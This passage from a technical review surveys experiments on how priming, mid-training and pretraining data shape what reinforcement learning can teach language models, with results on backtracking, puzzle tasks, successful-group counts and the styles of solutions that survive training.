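During reinforcement learning, the Llama model primed with all four behaviours came to use backtracking and verification more often, and backward chaining and subgoal setting less often. Yet backward chaining and subgoal setting each persisted when the model was primed with only that behaviour and backtracking. One possible explanation is that outcome reward can preserve a behaviour that merely accompanies success, but when four behaviours had to fit within 1,024 tokens, those that contributed least to success may have become rarer.

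Two control datasets tested whether extra training or extra text alone would help. One had an empty chain of thought, and the other had placeholder tokens matching the length of the reasoning in the dataset with all four behaviours. Llama reached about 30–35% after priming with either dataset, roughly the same as without priming. The empty examples harmed Qwen, which stopped exploring the behaviours it had shown before. This is the closest the study comes to removing backtracking from a model that already had it.

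The group also primed Llama on a version of the four-behaviour dataset that contained only wrong solutions. Llama did as well as it did after priming with correct solutions. The group concludes that the behaviours matter more than the correctness of the examples.

Priming on Countdown might teach something specific to Countdown, so the researchers also changed the model's earlier training. They used Qwen-2.5-32B to look for the four behaviours in OpenWebMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. Backtracking and verification were uncommon even there. They built one dataset from documents with the behaviours and another from documents with almost none, each with 8.3 million tokens. The same Qwen model rewrote both as questions, thoughts and answers.

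Llama was then mid-trained on one dataset or the other before reinforcement learning on Countdown. It matched Qwen after mid-training on the behaviour-rich dataset but improved little after mid-training on the other. This is the study's best control because the two datasets share a subject, format, length and rewriter. However, the rewriter was instructed to make sure the behaviours appeared in the behaviour-rich dataset, so the two datasets were not simply samples of what people write on the web.

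### Varying the number of backtracks

In *How Much Backtracking is Enough?*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked how much backtracking the priming examples should contain. They ran experiments with instruct versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 on Sudoku, Arc-1D, and Countdown with four to six numbers. In Arc-1D, the solver sees a few rows of coloured cells before and after a change, infers the rule and applies it to a new row.

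Programs wrote the examples. For Countdown and Sudoku, a solver found a correct path and then inserted a chosen number of detours into it. In one Countdown example with the target 124, the text calculates 47 − 27 = 20, then 20 × 10 = 200, then 200 − 47 = 153. It notes that 153 is wrong, returns to the second step and writes 200 − 76 = 124. That counts as one backtrack. After priming and reinforcement learning, the models scored as follows:

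| Task | Model | No backtracks | 1 | 2 (Sudoku: 5) | 3 (Sudoku: 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc-1D | Qwen 3B | 90.1% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Arc-1D | Qwen 7B | 94.1% | 92.1% | 89.3% | 91.4% |
| Arc-1D | Llama 3B | 91.5% | 85.3% | 87.2% | 82.6% |
| Countdown | Qwen 3B | 38.9% | 69.7% | 60.8% | 32.4% |
| Countdown | Qwen 7B | 38.6% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 31.4% |
| Countdown | Llama 3B | 37.6% | 63.0% | 48.2% | 44.4% |
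| Sudoku | Qwen 3B | 14.4% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 0.0% |
| Sudoku | Qwen 7B | 11.8% | 20.8% | 32.1% | 28.0% |
| Sudoku | Llama 3B | 9.6% | 23.4% | 25.2% | 26.9% |

The best number of backtracks in the examples was zero for Arc-1D, one for Countdown, and five or ten for Sudoku. Cai and colleagues conclude that examples for harder problems should include more backtracking. A later version of the paper adds a newer model, Qwen3.5-2B, which also did best on Countdown with one backtrack (47.6%, against 35.2% with none).

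The Countdown result is the most consistent, with the same winner in all four models. The Sudoku result is less secure. Qwen 3B's scores go from 14.4% to zero, up to 28.9% and back to zero, a pattern that difficulty does not explain. Some of these runs probably collapsed for other reasons. Sudoku answers from the models primed with backtracking averaged 7,000 to 7,700 tokens, and the study's token limits ranged up to about 8,000, so the limit may have cut some answers short. The tasks also differ in much more than difficulty, and three are too few to establish a general rule.

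The 31-point gap on Countdown between priming with one backtrack and priming with none also overstates what backtracking added. Qwen 3B reached 47.9% after reinforcement learning without priming. Compared with that baseline, priming with one backtrack gained about 22 points, while priming with direct solutions lost nine. The examples without backtracking may have taught the model to commit to its first attempt.

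On Arc-1D, the unprimed model reached 23.4%, while the model primed on examples without backtracking reached 90.1%. The program that wrote those examples chose from a small pool of rules, and the examples probably taught the model which rules to expect. Priming can thus raise scores a great deal by teaching the task, with no search involved.

Sudoku without priming was a complete failure, although the reward curve could suggest otherwise. An answer earned 0.1 for the right format and 0.9 for an exactly correct grid, with nothing for a grid that was nearly right. The average reward settled at 0.1, as it would if every attempt earned

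0.1 + 0 = 0.1

The model had learned to put its reasoning and answer between the required markers, but it solved no test puzzles. It could not improve further, because the algorithm has nothing to reinforce when all attempts earn the same reward.

### Backtracking against parallel sampling

The models in these two studies had unknown habits from pretraining. Qin and colleagues avoided this by training models from scratch, with 17 million weights for Countdown and 38 million for Sudoku. For each puzzle, they trained one model on transcripts of a depth-first search and another on the correct solutions alone. A depth-first search follows one path to its end before going back to try another.

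They then gave both models the same amount of computation. The backtracking model used it to write one long answer, while the direct model wrote many short, independent answers and counted as successful if any was correct. This second method, called parallel sampling, suits puzzles in which a program can easily pick out a correct answer. Long answers take more computation per token, because each token draws on all the earlier ones. By the group's formula, one search of 4,096 tokens takes the smaller model about 1.4 times as much computation as eight answers of 512 tokens.

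The direct model did better than the backtracking model on Countdown at every budget, but the backtracking model did better on Sudoku. This was partly because the backtracking model for Countdown had learned a poor search. It tended to make many mistakes on the same puzzles where the program that wrote its training transcripts had made many. The direct model had no search to copy, and it needed fewer than ten attempts for most of the puzzles it could solve. Larger backtracking models did no better on Countdown, apparently because the search behind the transcripts solved only 57% of puzzles. Larger models did improve on Sudoku, where the search solved about 98%.

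The depth of the puzzles also matters. A four-number Countdown puzzle takes three steps, while the Sudoku grids had 50 to 60 empty cells. One wrong digit can ruin a whole grid, so starting over wastes far more work than going back one step. To test this explanation, the researchers made the Countdown puzzles deeper by joining two into one. The direct model's lead shrank and in some cases reversed. When they filled in ten more cells of each Sudoku grid, the backtracking model's lead also shrank, though this was clear only for the larger of two model sizes.

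Finally, they continued training both Countdown models with GRPO on the same puzzles as before. The backtracking model improved from 51% of the 200 test puzzles to nearly 70%. This was more than the 57% solved by the search it had learned from, and its pattern of mistakes was less like that search's than before. The direct model improved to about 42% on its first attempt. It had previously solved all of these puzzles within 64 attempts, and further attempts now helped it less than before. This is the sharpening described earlier. With 200 test puzzles, each percentage has a margin of error of about seven points, which is small compared with the differences.

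These findings fit those of Gandhi and of Cai once we account for the number of attempts. The two earlier studies scored a single answer, which favours models that try several candidates within it. When parallel sampling lets the direct model try several candidates too, backtracking loses its advantage on Countdown. Reinforcement learning also scores answers one at a time, so it favours backtracking in the same way. Even after GRPO, the backtracking model only roughly equalled the direct model's pre-GRPO performance with parallel sampling. On shallow puzzles, backtracking therefore seems to help mainly by letting a model make more attempts before it answers. The case for backtracking as a better way to search depends on results from deep puzzles such as Sudoku, on which Qin and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning.

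An experiment with a special backtracking token also separates the two effects. In *Step Back to Leap Forward*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama models with 1 and 3 billion weights on Countdown solutions and on partial solutions that ended in a mistake followed by the token. They left the mistakes out of the training loss, so the models learned to mark mistakes without learning to make them.

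When the 1-billion-weight model generated a single answer by always choosing the most likely token, the new training made almost no difference. It solved 28.9% of puzzles, compared with 28.6% after training on solutions alone. It solved 70.7% when it generated 32 continuations, used the backtrack token to screen them and returned the one it assigned the highest probability. Allowing it to go back a step and try again raised this only to 73.5%, so nearly all the gain came from generating and filtering many drafts.

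Yang and colleagues then trained the model on the correct solutions that this procedure found. After one round, its accuracy on single answers rose by about 40 percentage points. This resembles outcome reward, because the solutions were selected only by their results. But the model learned from solutions that the search had found, so it could produce them without repeating the search. Improvement after a stage of search can therefore reflect a better first guess.

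### Raising and lowering the chance of success

Experiments from 2026 change how often the starting model produces the desired output, whatever behaviour leads to it. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) first tried to make models produce one film quotation. They used supervised training to make the quotation more likely in one copy of each model and less likely in another, and left a third copy unchanged. They then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only answers containing the whole quotation. The table gives the share of answers with the quotation before and after reinforcement learning.

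| Model | Chance raised | Unchanged | Chance lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.8% → 100% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 28.8% → 99.6% | 3.5% → 99.9% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.0% → 98.7% | 0.5% → 10.0% | 0% → 0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 8.0% → 92.5% | 0.3% → 0.7% | 0% → 0% |

No model that started at zero learned the quotation, and every model that started at 3.5% or more learned it almost perfectly.

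The researchers repeated the experiment with a 2025 AIME problem, which is to count the pairs of integers from −100 to 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor is zero for 67 pairs, the second for 51, and both for one, so the answer is 117. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially got this right in 3.9% of attempts, and outcome reward raised that to 10.2%. It raised the rate from 26.6% to 85.9% in a copy first trained on the correct answer, but the rate stayed at zero in a copy first trained to avoid that answer.

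When Clay and colleagues added partial credit for five intermediate steps, judged by another language model, the unchanged model reached 92.2%. The suppressed copy still never gave the right answer, but its average reward rose to about 0.6, so it had learned some of the steps. The unchanged model had therefore failed earlier because the reward was all-or-nothing, not because it could not learn the solution.

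These experiments confirm that outcome reward needs some initial success, but they are weak evidence about search, because reciting a quotation requires no search and a model trained repeatedly on one AIME problem can memorize its answer. Factors other than initial success also matter. Qwen2-7B went from 3.5% to 99.9% on the quotation, whereas Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started slightly higher on the AIME problem and stalled near 10%.

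In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) used tasks that a model could not solve by memorizing a single answer. One operation moves the first digit of a five-digit string to the end, and another adds three to the first digit, wrapping from 9 to 0. Applied in that order, they turn 48215 into 82154 and then into 12154. The test problems required sequences of two to four operations, and the model received a reward only if every step was correct.

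Qu taught both operations to three models with 1 to 1.7 billion weights, but never showed them a sequence that mixed the two. The models performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of 150 mixed problems, with 64 attempts at each. After GRPO, the two Qwen models still solved none, while Gemma-3-1B averaged 47.6% over three runs. Its training records later showed that it could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems before GRPO, so a few successes in the training samples may have been enough for GRPO to work.

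A hundred examples of mixed sequences changed the outcome for the two Qwen models. Qwen3-1.7B now rose from 6.4% to 45.2%, and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 4.6% to 31.1%. A model can therefore have all the parts of a solution but fail to learn from outcome reward because it never combines them. Likewise, checking and returning to an earlier step may be of little use to a model that never combines them in a successful answer.

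This suggests another reading of the Llama experiment. Priming with backtracking lets a model try several candidates per answer, which should make its first successes more common, and reinforcement learning could then build on them. If so, any other change that made success equally common might have worked as well. To decide between the two readings, researchers would have to compare primed models that start with the same accuracy but backtrack by different amounts.

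### Other properties of the starting model

Two studies on tasks other than puzzles suggest that starting accuracy does not fully explain the results of later reinforcement learning. *OPD Before RL* (2026) compares ordinary supervised priming with on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's guidance on text the model itself generated. The two methods brought Qwen2.5-3B to similar scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, but later reinforcement learning improved the distilled model substantially more. In two larger models, longer supervised priming led to lower final scores. The rewards came from grading answers against lists of criteria, so the results may not apply to puzzles with a single checkable answer.

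Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Before Search*, gave several models the same reward for answering questions by looking up documents. ("Search" in the title means document retrieval.) The models had to plan the lookups in advance and summarize what they found. They failed in different ways:

- Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had very low entropy, meaning that it put almost all its probability on a few next tokens. It rarely tried anything new and did not learn to plan properly.
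- Qwen3-4B-Base trained steadily for about 50 steps. Its entropy then rose sharply, its format broke down and it stopped earning reward.
- Qwen2.5-3B-Base succeeded if it learned to summarize documents before it learned to plan, and collapsed if it learned the skills in the opposite order.

Priming prevented these failures, but the source of the examples mattered. The researchers primed three models with examples from either the successful 3-billion-weight model or Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. All the examples led to correct answers. Average accuracy was 1.4 points higher with the smaller model's examples, and two of the three models often collapsed during reinforcement learning after priming with the larger model's examples. Qian and colleagues suggest that the target models could not reliably reproduce the larger model's style. However, the smaller model had already trained on this exact task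 and reward, and the larger one had not, so the smaller model's examples may have suited the task better.

### Whether behaviour matters more than correctness

Gandhi and colleagues' direct evidence for this claim is narrow. They compared correct and wrong priming examples only in Llama-3.2-3B. They report no repeated runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made in training. The whole study applied reinforcement learning to only two base models, both with about 3 billion weights, and on only one task, Countdown.

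Cai and colleagues tested more tasks. They first trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct by reinforcement learning on each of eight tasks, then used correct and wrong answers from the trained models to prime fresh copies. The model trained on Sudoku produced no correct answers, which left seven tasks for the comparison. Correct and wrong answers had similar effects on all of these except a puzzle about statements that refer to one another. On Countdown with a 7-billion-weight model, scores after the two kinds of priming differed by only three points. This study does not report repeated seeds either.

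On most of the eight tasks, however, the models that supplied the examples reasoned without backtracking. Their wrong examples could not have taught much backtracking, yet still helped on some tasks. Cai and colleagues suspect that a familiar format was enough to help the trained model start learning.

A Countdown solution is wrong if it does not reach the target, even if every step in it is sound. If the five-line answer for 20, 14 and 40 had stopped after its fourth candidate, it would have been wrong but still a good example of how to try and reject candidates. The wrong examples from Claude may have been similar, in which case models trained on them still learned a useful procedure.

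Cai and colleagues also took their best backtracking examples and paired each question with the reasoning and answer for a different question. The format and the backtracking phrases were unchanged, but training became extremely ineffective. On Countdown and Arc-1D, the models' rewards rose only negligibly and stalled after 60 to 80 updates. One model learned to use the language of backtracking without searching. In a Countdown answer, it announced that its result was wrong, went back to the second step and declared the next result a match, but its final expression did not correspond to its steps.

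Shuffled examples also teach a model to ignore the question, which may be hard to unlearn, so shuffling is not a neutral control. Together with the success of priming on wrong solutions, the result still supports a narrower version of the claim, that priming examples can reach a wrong answer as long as their reasoning is about the problem at hand.

Format alone cannot explain the Countdown results, because the examples with an empty chain of thought also showed Llama how to present an answer, and they did not help. Format may explain more on other tasks. For example, Cai and colleagues marked an Arc-1D answer wrong if it had commas between the numbers. They also rejected Countdown answers with an equals sign. Some of the very low scores before training, such as 0.4% on Countdown for Qwen 3B, may therefore reflect format as well as ability.

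Length is harder to rule out. In the Countdown experiment by Cai and colleagues, outputs averaged 109 tokens in examples without backtracking and 796 in those with one backtrack, so these conditions differ in both length and backtracking. Length does not explain the differences among one, two and three backtracks, though. Outputs averaged 883 tokens with two backtracks and 745 with three, both close to the average for one, but Qwen 3B's accuracy fell from 69.7% with one backtrack to 60.8% with two and 32.4% with three.

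Gandhi and colleagues' placeholder examples show that length without content does not help. Because the placeholders contain no arithmetic, the result leaves open whether the content has to include checking and backtracking. None of these studies tried a closer control, which would prime a model with equally long lists of candidate expressions for the right puzzle, without verdicts or backtracking.

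## Models pretrained from scratch on known data

Priming changes a few of a model's behaviors, but much of what the model was trained on remains unknown. To know all of the training data, some researchers start from random weights and write the whole pretraining corpus themselves. If no problem in the corpus takes more than ten steps, the model cannot have memorized a correct fifteen-step solution. The researchers can also pretrain a second model on a corpus that differs in one respect, run the same reinforcement learning on both models, and attribute any difference in the results to that change.

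These experiments are less realistic than commercial pretraining. A program writes the corpus, usually about one kind of problem and in one style of solution. The language in one experiment has only 108 different tokens. Such a corpus contains none of the proofs, bug reports and arguments from which a commercial model might pick up checking and backtracking. The models are also small, often with around 100 million weights or fewer. Some groups instead pretrain on selected open datasets. They keep real text and know which documents the model was trained on, but they cannot list every skill the model could learn from them.

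### Problems longer than any in pretraining

Zhang and colleagues pretrained models with 100 million weights on 10 billion tokens of arithmetic word problems. A program generated a graph in which each quantity depends on others through addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, then turned the graph into a word problem about animals in a zoo, schools in a city or films at a festival. The number of operations sets the difficulty. In one problem, a city has 3 high schools, as many elementary schools as high schools, and 2 medical schools, so it has 3 + 3 + 2 = 8 schools.

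Every pretraining problem came with a worked solution and took 2 to 10 operations. After pretraining, the model solved nearly all problems of this length within 128 attempts, some problems with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers counted an answer as correct only if every intermediate quantity was also right, which makes success by luck unlikely even with 128 attempts.

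They then trained four copies with GRPO, each on about 200,000 problems from a different range: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations. The reward rose in the two middle ranges and stalled in the easiest and the hardest. On problems within the pretraining range, all four copies showed only the sharpening described earlier. On longer problems, training on 11–14 operations consistently raised pass@128, by as much as 42 percentage points. The gain extended to problems with 15 to 20 operations, which that copy had not been trained on at any stage.

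Zhang and colleagues use this result to reconcile earlier studies. They argue that researchers who found only sharpening had tested mathematics and code that pretraining covered well, while those who found new abilities had used synthetic tasks that pretraining hardly covered. The argument is stronger for the longer problems than for the short ones, because pass@128 within the pretraining range was already close to 100% and could not have risen much whatever the model learned.

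The group also varied the share of the pretraining corpus made up of its hardest problems, those with 8 to 10 operations. A larger share produced a better final model. But reinforcement learning on problems with 11–14 operations added most when the share was 20%, raising pass@128 on problems with 15–20 operations by more than 22 points. It added less when the share was half, because the base model had less left to learn.

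*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reuses these word problems to check predictions that it derives by proof.

### How much exposure a new setting needs

Zhang and colleagues tested how much pretraining on school problems a model needs to extend its reasoning from zoos to schools. They pretrained models on zoo problems with up to 20 operations and a varying share of school problems, all with only two operations. They then applied reinforcement learning using equal numbers of zoo and school problems of every length.

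When school problems made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models did not learn to solve the longer ones. At 1%, they learned to solve even those with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. One percent of this corpus is up to 100 million tokens, so the exposure was still large in absolute terms.

The 1% figure also depends on what the rare examples contain, so it is not a general threshold. In another experiment, school problems again made up 0.1% of the corpus but required up to 20 operations. The model transferred its skills to school problems even when reinforcement learning used only zoo problems. Examples covering this full range helped transfer more than the same share of elementary examples did.

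Transfer also depends on the share of school problems used in reinforcement learning. When two-operation school problems made up 1% of the pretraining data, reinforcement learning with 0% or 1% school problems produced little transfer. Training with 10% raised pass@128 on school problems by more than 76 points, and larger shares added little.

### Mid-training and rewards for correct steps

Mid-training and reinforcement learning compete for the same computing budget. Zhang and colleagues converted the cost of reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of ordinary training tokens:

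equivalent tokens = 5/3 × problems × attempts per problem × tokens per attempt

The factor is above 1 because the model must generate each token before learning from it, and a frozen copy of the model must also process it. By this formula, 100 steps of reinforcement learning use about as much compute as mid-training on 2.1 billion tokens, if each step has 1,024 problems with six attempts per problem and 2,048 tokens per attempt.

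The best division of the budget between mid-training and reinforcement learning depended on the length of the problems. On problems with 11 to 14 operations, which both stages trained on, pass@1 was highest when 80% of the budget went to mid-training. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage included, it was highest when 80% went to reinforcement learning. Combining the stages beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on these longer problems. With a total budget of 8.4 billion tokens or more, however, reinforcement learning alone gave the highest pass@128 on them. Mid-training may therefore save computation but not be necessary for the longest problems.

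The group also tested rewarding correct steps as well as correct answers. Of the mixtures they tried, 20% weight on the answer and 80% on the steps gave the best balance. Rewards that included the steps raised pass@1 on the longest problems by 4–5% and reduced the number of solutions with missing or wrongly connected steps. Some improvement is unsurprising, because the grading also required every step to be correct, so these models were trained on part of what they were graded on.

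### The key and the hammer

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues built a game in which the model must decide when to give up on a familiar action, whereas a word problem only requires it to compute one correct answer. A locked chest blocks the exit, and a key and a hammer lie beside it. In the normal world, the key works 80% of the time and the hammer never works. In a changed world, the key never works and the hammer always does. A failed attempt produces only the word "nothing", so when the key fails, the player cannot tell whether the cause is bad luck or a changed world.

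If a fraction ν of chests are changed, the probability that this chest is changed after k failures of the key is

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) × 0.2^k)

because a working key fails k times in a row with probability 0.2^k. With ν = 0.05, the probability rises from 5% to 21% after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. If only one attempt remains, the hammer wins with probability π and the key with probability 0.8 × (1 − π). The hammer is the better choice once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, so the best player tries the key twice and then switches.

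The group wrote 9 million games for each corpus and used them to train models with 10.7 million weights. The games covered nine test rules like the one about the chest and 30 other rules. A scripted player switched tools with probability π(k), and the models matched this closely. After two failures, their probability of choosing the hammer was 56%, compared with 57% under the formula. GRPO with a reward for leaving the room in time then raised this probability to 77% after two failures, when switching helps, and lowered it from 22% to 10% after one failure, when switching does not help.

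The researchers then made the timely switch rare. In most games of the new corpora, the player kept using the key until it had failed four times, which was too late to win under the step limits in reinforcement learning. Depending on the mixture, the player switched in between 1 in 23 and 1 in 23,000 of the decisions that followed two failures. The researchers ran GRPO 210 times across seven levels of rarity and three group sizes. The model learned to switch on none of the nine rules in 138 runs, on all nine in 53, and on some of them in only 19.

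At the most frequent level, 21 of 30 runs learned the switch. At 1 in 232 decisions or fewer, none of the 90 runs did, and training reduced the hammer's small initial probability in the base model by a quarter to a half. The key still worked in most games, so GRPO kept reinforcing its use.

In successful runs, the models learned a general habit of trying the other tool after the usual one fails. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one of the rules, yet its probability of switching tools on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Outcome reward can therefore spread a behaviour to kinds of problems where it has never succeeded, but the behaviour must succeed often enough during the run on other problems that share the same habit.

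### Counting successful groups

Runs with the same settings often ended differently, but Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues could predict a run's odds of learning the switch from the base model. They counted successful groups. A group is a set of attempts at one problem, and it is successful if at least one attempt makes the timely switch and wins. If each attempt does so with probability p, a group of N attempts is successful with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. The sum of these probabilities over all groups in a run is the expected number of successful groups. Runs had a 10% chance of learning the switch when this number was about 10, a 50% chance when it was about 35, and a 90% chance when it was about 80.

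For example, suppose that p is 0.05 and the budget allows 1,024 attempts. These make 256 groups of 4 or 16 groups of 64:

256 × (1 − 0.95^4) = 256 × 0.185 ≈ 47 successful groups

16 × (1 − 0.95^64) = 16 × 0.962 ≈ 15 successful groups

About 51 attempts win in either case, but a group of 64 contains about three of these wins on average and still counts only once. The curve fitted to 400 runs gives a 66% chance of learning the switch with 47 groups and an 18% chance with 15.

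The researchers explain that a second win adds little because the group's update already favours the hammer. This does not follow from the GRPO formula alone, which gives a lone win a stronger push in a larger group (an advantage of 0.98 in a group of 64, but only 0.75 in a group of 4). The variety of problems may also matter. With groups of 256, the usual budget of 102,400 attempts covers only 400 problems, and about 20 of these have a changed chest on which the hammer can win. One of ten such runs learned the switch, compared with nine of ten with groups of 4.

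The case for the count therefore rests on how well it predicts. In all thirteen training recipes tested, it predicted better than the number of winning attempts or the number of distinct problems. The recipes differed in learning rate, optimizer, GRPO version and model size (1.3 million to 85 million weights). The number of groups needed varied with the recipe. For example, a lower learning rate raised it two- to threefold.

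Some behaviours that reinforcement learning fails to discover on one budget can be learned on a larger one, because the expected number of successful groups grows in proportion to the number of groups. When the corpus showed the switch in 1 of 232 decisions, no run learned it on the usual budget. Working backwards from the researchers' predictions, that budget supplied about ten successful groups, even with small groups of attempts. Four times the budget would supply about 40, giving a run slightly better than even odds of learning the switch, and eight times would supply about 80. The researchers ran 20 models at these larger budgets. Based on the expected number of successful groups, 15.1 of them should have learned the switch, and 15 did. By the same calculation, a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the usual budget for slightly better than even odds.

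Success became less common when the researchers divided one budget among restarts from the base model. Nine of ten seeds learned the switch in a single long run, but only three of ten learned it in any of eight short runs. Each restart discarded the progress the previous run had made towards its first successes. Repeating problems helped, because the model's chance of success on a problem grew with practice.

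The count may explain why training on 17–20 operations failed in the word-problem experiment. If the base model solved such problems once in 100,000 attempts, one pass through 204,800 problems with six attempts each would produce about 12 successful groups. The figure of 35 comes from a different task and may not apply, but a larger budget might have moved the edge of competence outwards. Zhang and colleagues did not test a larger budget on problems with 17–20 operations.

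It is not yet known whether the count holds for models pretrained on real text. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried the game on OLMo-3-7B, but the model's final version won only 60% of normal games, mostly because it gave invalid commands in the others. They therefore could not train it on the game.

### Shortcuts that the corpus never contained

The pretraining data for the key-and-hammer game contained the right action, even if rarely. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, used a corpus with no examples of the strategy their model later learned. The model rewrites strings of letters by fixed rules. For example, if *dff* contracts to *b*, *ae* to *c* and *bc* to *a*, then *dffae* becomes *bae*, then *bc*, then *a*. The pretraining text consisted of random sequences of single contractions and expansions, which are contractions in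 reverse. In reinforcement learning, the model had to reduce a long string to one particular letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time exceeded that limit.

The base model solved none of the 32 hardest test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO, models solved problems of this difficulty within 16 attempts. They had learned to combine rules, for instance by rewriting *bae* directly as *a*. These combined rewrites became more common than single contractions after about 12,500 training steps, and the models reused the same ones across problems.

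The reward did not check whether the steps were valid, so a model could also have been rewarded for taking false shortcuts. Abdulsalam and colleagues found few false shortcuts after GRPO and many more after training only on successful attempts. They attribute the difference to GRPO's use of failed attempts. If a bad habit appears in some successful attempts but is more common in failed ones, GRPO makes it rarer, while training only on successes teaches the model to copy it. Outcome reward can still strengthen useless habits, mainly those that are no more common in failures than in successes.

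The researchers also varied the pretraining text. Models learned the shortcuts sooner when contractions tended to follow one another. Models trained on a control corpus, in which contractions were as common but more scattered, did much worse. How often an operation appears in the pretraining text may therefore matter less than whether it appears as part of a longer procedure.

To test a larger model, the group taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits one element at a time and then applied GRPO. At four levels of difficulty that required shortcuts, the model then solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts. Before GRPO, it rarely solved any within 1,024 attempts. Because Qwen3's pretraining data is unknown, the researchers used made-up symbols for the circuit elements to limit how much the model could rely on memory.

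### Mixtures of open datasets

A corpus of real documents contains several ways of solving the same problem. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) studied which of these ways survives reinforcement learning. They pretrained models with 150 million and 1 billion weights on mathematical web pages, code and up to three collections of solved problems. Two of the collections, TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1, contain solutions written as program code, each in a recognizable style. The third, OpenMathInstruct2, contains solutions in ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models with PPO on GSM8K questions and tracked the style of each answer.

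In almost every run, the model switched to a single style within one pass over the training questions, and its accuracy rose most during that pass. In a 150-million-parameter model pretrained on all three collections, the majority answer among 64 samples became correct about 5% more often, while pass@64 fell slightly by the end. A stronger penalty for moving away from the base model preserved some of the other styles and held pass@64 steady, with about the same pass@1.

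The style that remained after reinforcement learning was usually, but not always, the most accurate one. One small model began with 62% of its answers in the OpenMathInstruct1 style and 28% in the TinyGSM style, and reinforcement learning shifted it to TinyGSM, which was more accurate. When the researchers doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the base model had a similar mix of styles and a similar order of accuracy, but reinforcement learning led to OpenMathInstruct1 and a lower final score. A style's initial frequency and accuracy therefore do not always determine which style remains.

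Model size also changed the outcome. With the same pretraining mixture, the 150-million-weight model settled on TinyGSM code, while the 1-billion-weight model settled on ordinary language, even though that was initially its rarest style and TinyGSM was more accurate. A small model's behaviour may therefore not predict a larger one's. For example, a small model might drop written search in favour of a direct method, while a larger one trained on the same data might do the opposite.

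Changes in style did not explain all of the gains. After training on GSM8K alone, one of the larger models improved from 33.4% to 43.6% on the harder MATH-500. However, the models that improved most on MATH-500 had seen similar problems in pretraining.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) came to a different conclusion about pass@k in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens of open data and applied GRPO to checkpoints saved during pretraining. At the 4-billion-token checkpoint, GRPO raised pass@1 on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. This figure excludes runs that failed to improve, as some random seeds did at this early stage.

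Applying GRPO directly to the pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32. When the group first trained the model on worked solutions, GRPO raised pass@1 further but lowered pass@32. They conclude that sharpening comes from the supervised stage that usually precedes reinforcement learning. The fall in pass@64 that Zhao and colleagues saw may have a related cause, since their pretraining data included millions of questions joined to solutions. But the first group's corpus also contained some such material, so the two may differ only in how much they included.

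Bansal and colleagues also compared two ways of preparing a model for harder problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pretraining substantially increased the gain from GRPO on MATH. Quadrupling the model's size improved the base model but did not increase the gain.

### When puzzle solutions enter training

The timing of the relevant data can matter as well as the amount. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pretrained a model with 124 million weights on 20 billion tokens, mostly web text, and trained it on puzzles about who lives on which floor of a tower, using about 800,000 worked solutions supplied by a program.

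In one puzzle, the occupied floors are 6, 13, 23, 28, 31 and 38, and Zoe lives three floors above Ella. Only 31 and 28 differ by three, so Zoe lives on 31 and Ella on 28. Other clues refer to people indirectly, as in "Ava's best friend". Reinforcement learning added combinations that the solutions never used, such as "the best friend of the person on the highest floor".

The group compared training on the solutions in mid-training, the usual order, with mixing them into the last fifth of pretraining and again into reinforcement learning. The best mixed runs ended with higher accuracy on the new combinations and on larger puzzles. Mixing also did less damage to the model's ability to predict ordinary text.

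The mixed approach's advantage is less clear than it looks from the final scores. The researchers tried 25 mixed settings and only six in the usual order, with two seeds per setting, so the mixed approach had more chances to produce a high score. At intermediate computing budgets, the usual order was more accurate on the two main tests. The researchers used MaxRL, an algorithm that learns only from correct attempts and gives more weight to those on problems the model rarely solves, so the results may differ under GRPO.

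The table gives the accuracy of the six runs in the usual order on puzzles with eight or nine people. The learning rate sets the size of each weight change in mid-training.

| Passes over the solutions | Learning rate | Familiar clues, before RL | New combinations, before RL | New combinations, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002 | 78.8% | 1.2% | 21.8% |
| 2 | 0.0002 | 87.0% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
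| 4 | 0.0002 | 90.7% | 2.0% | 15.2% |
| 1 | 0.00005 | 65.2% | 2.1% | 12.2% |
| 2 | 0.00005 | 78.8% | 2.1% | 12.7% |
| 4 | 0.00005 | 87.7% | 1.9% | 18.8% |

The model with the lowest starting accuracy on the new combinations finished second, and the one with the highest finished last. The model that had learned the familiar clues best also finished well behind the leader. With so few runs, the exact order may be partly due to chance, but accuracy before reinforcement learning was a poor guide to accuracy afterwards. Qu draws a similar conclusion from earlier work and proposes choosing mid-training data that teaches the skills reinforcement learning will later combine, rather than data that gives the best immediate score.

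### Which of these tasks require search

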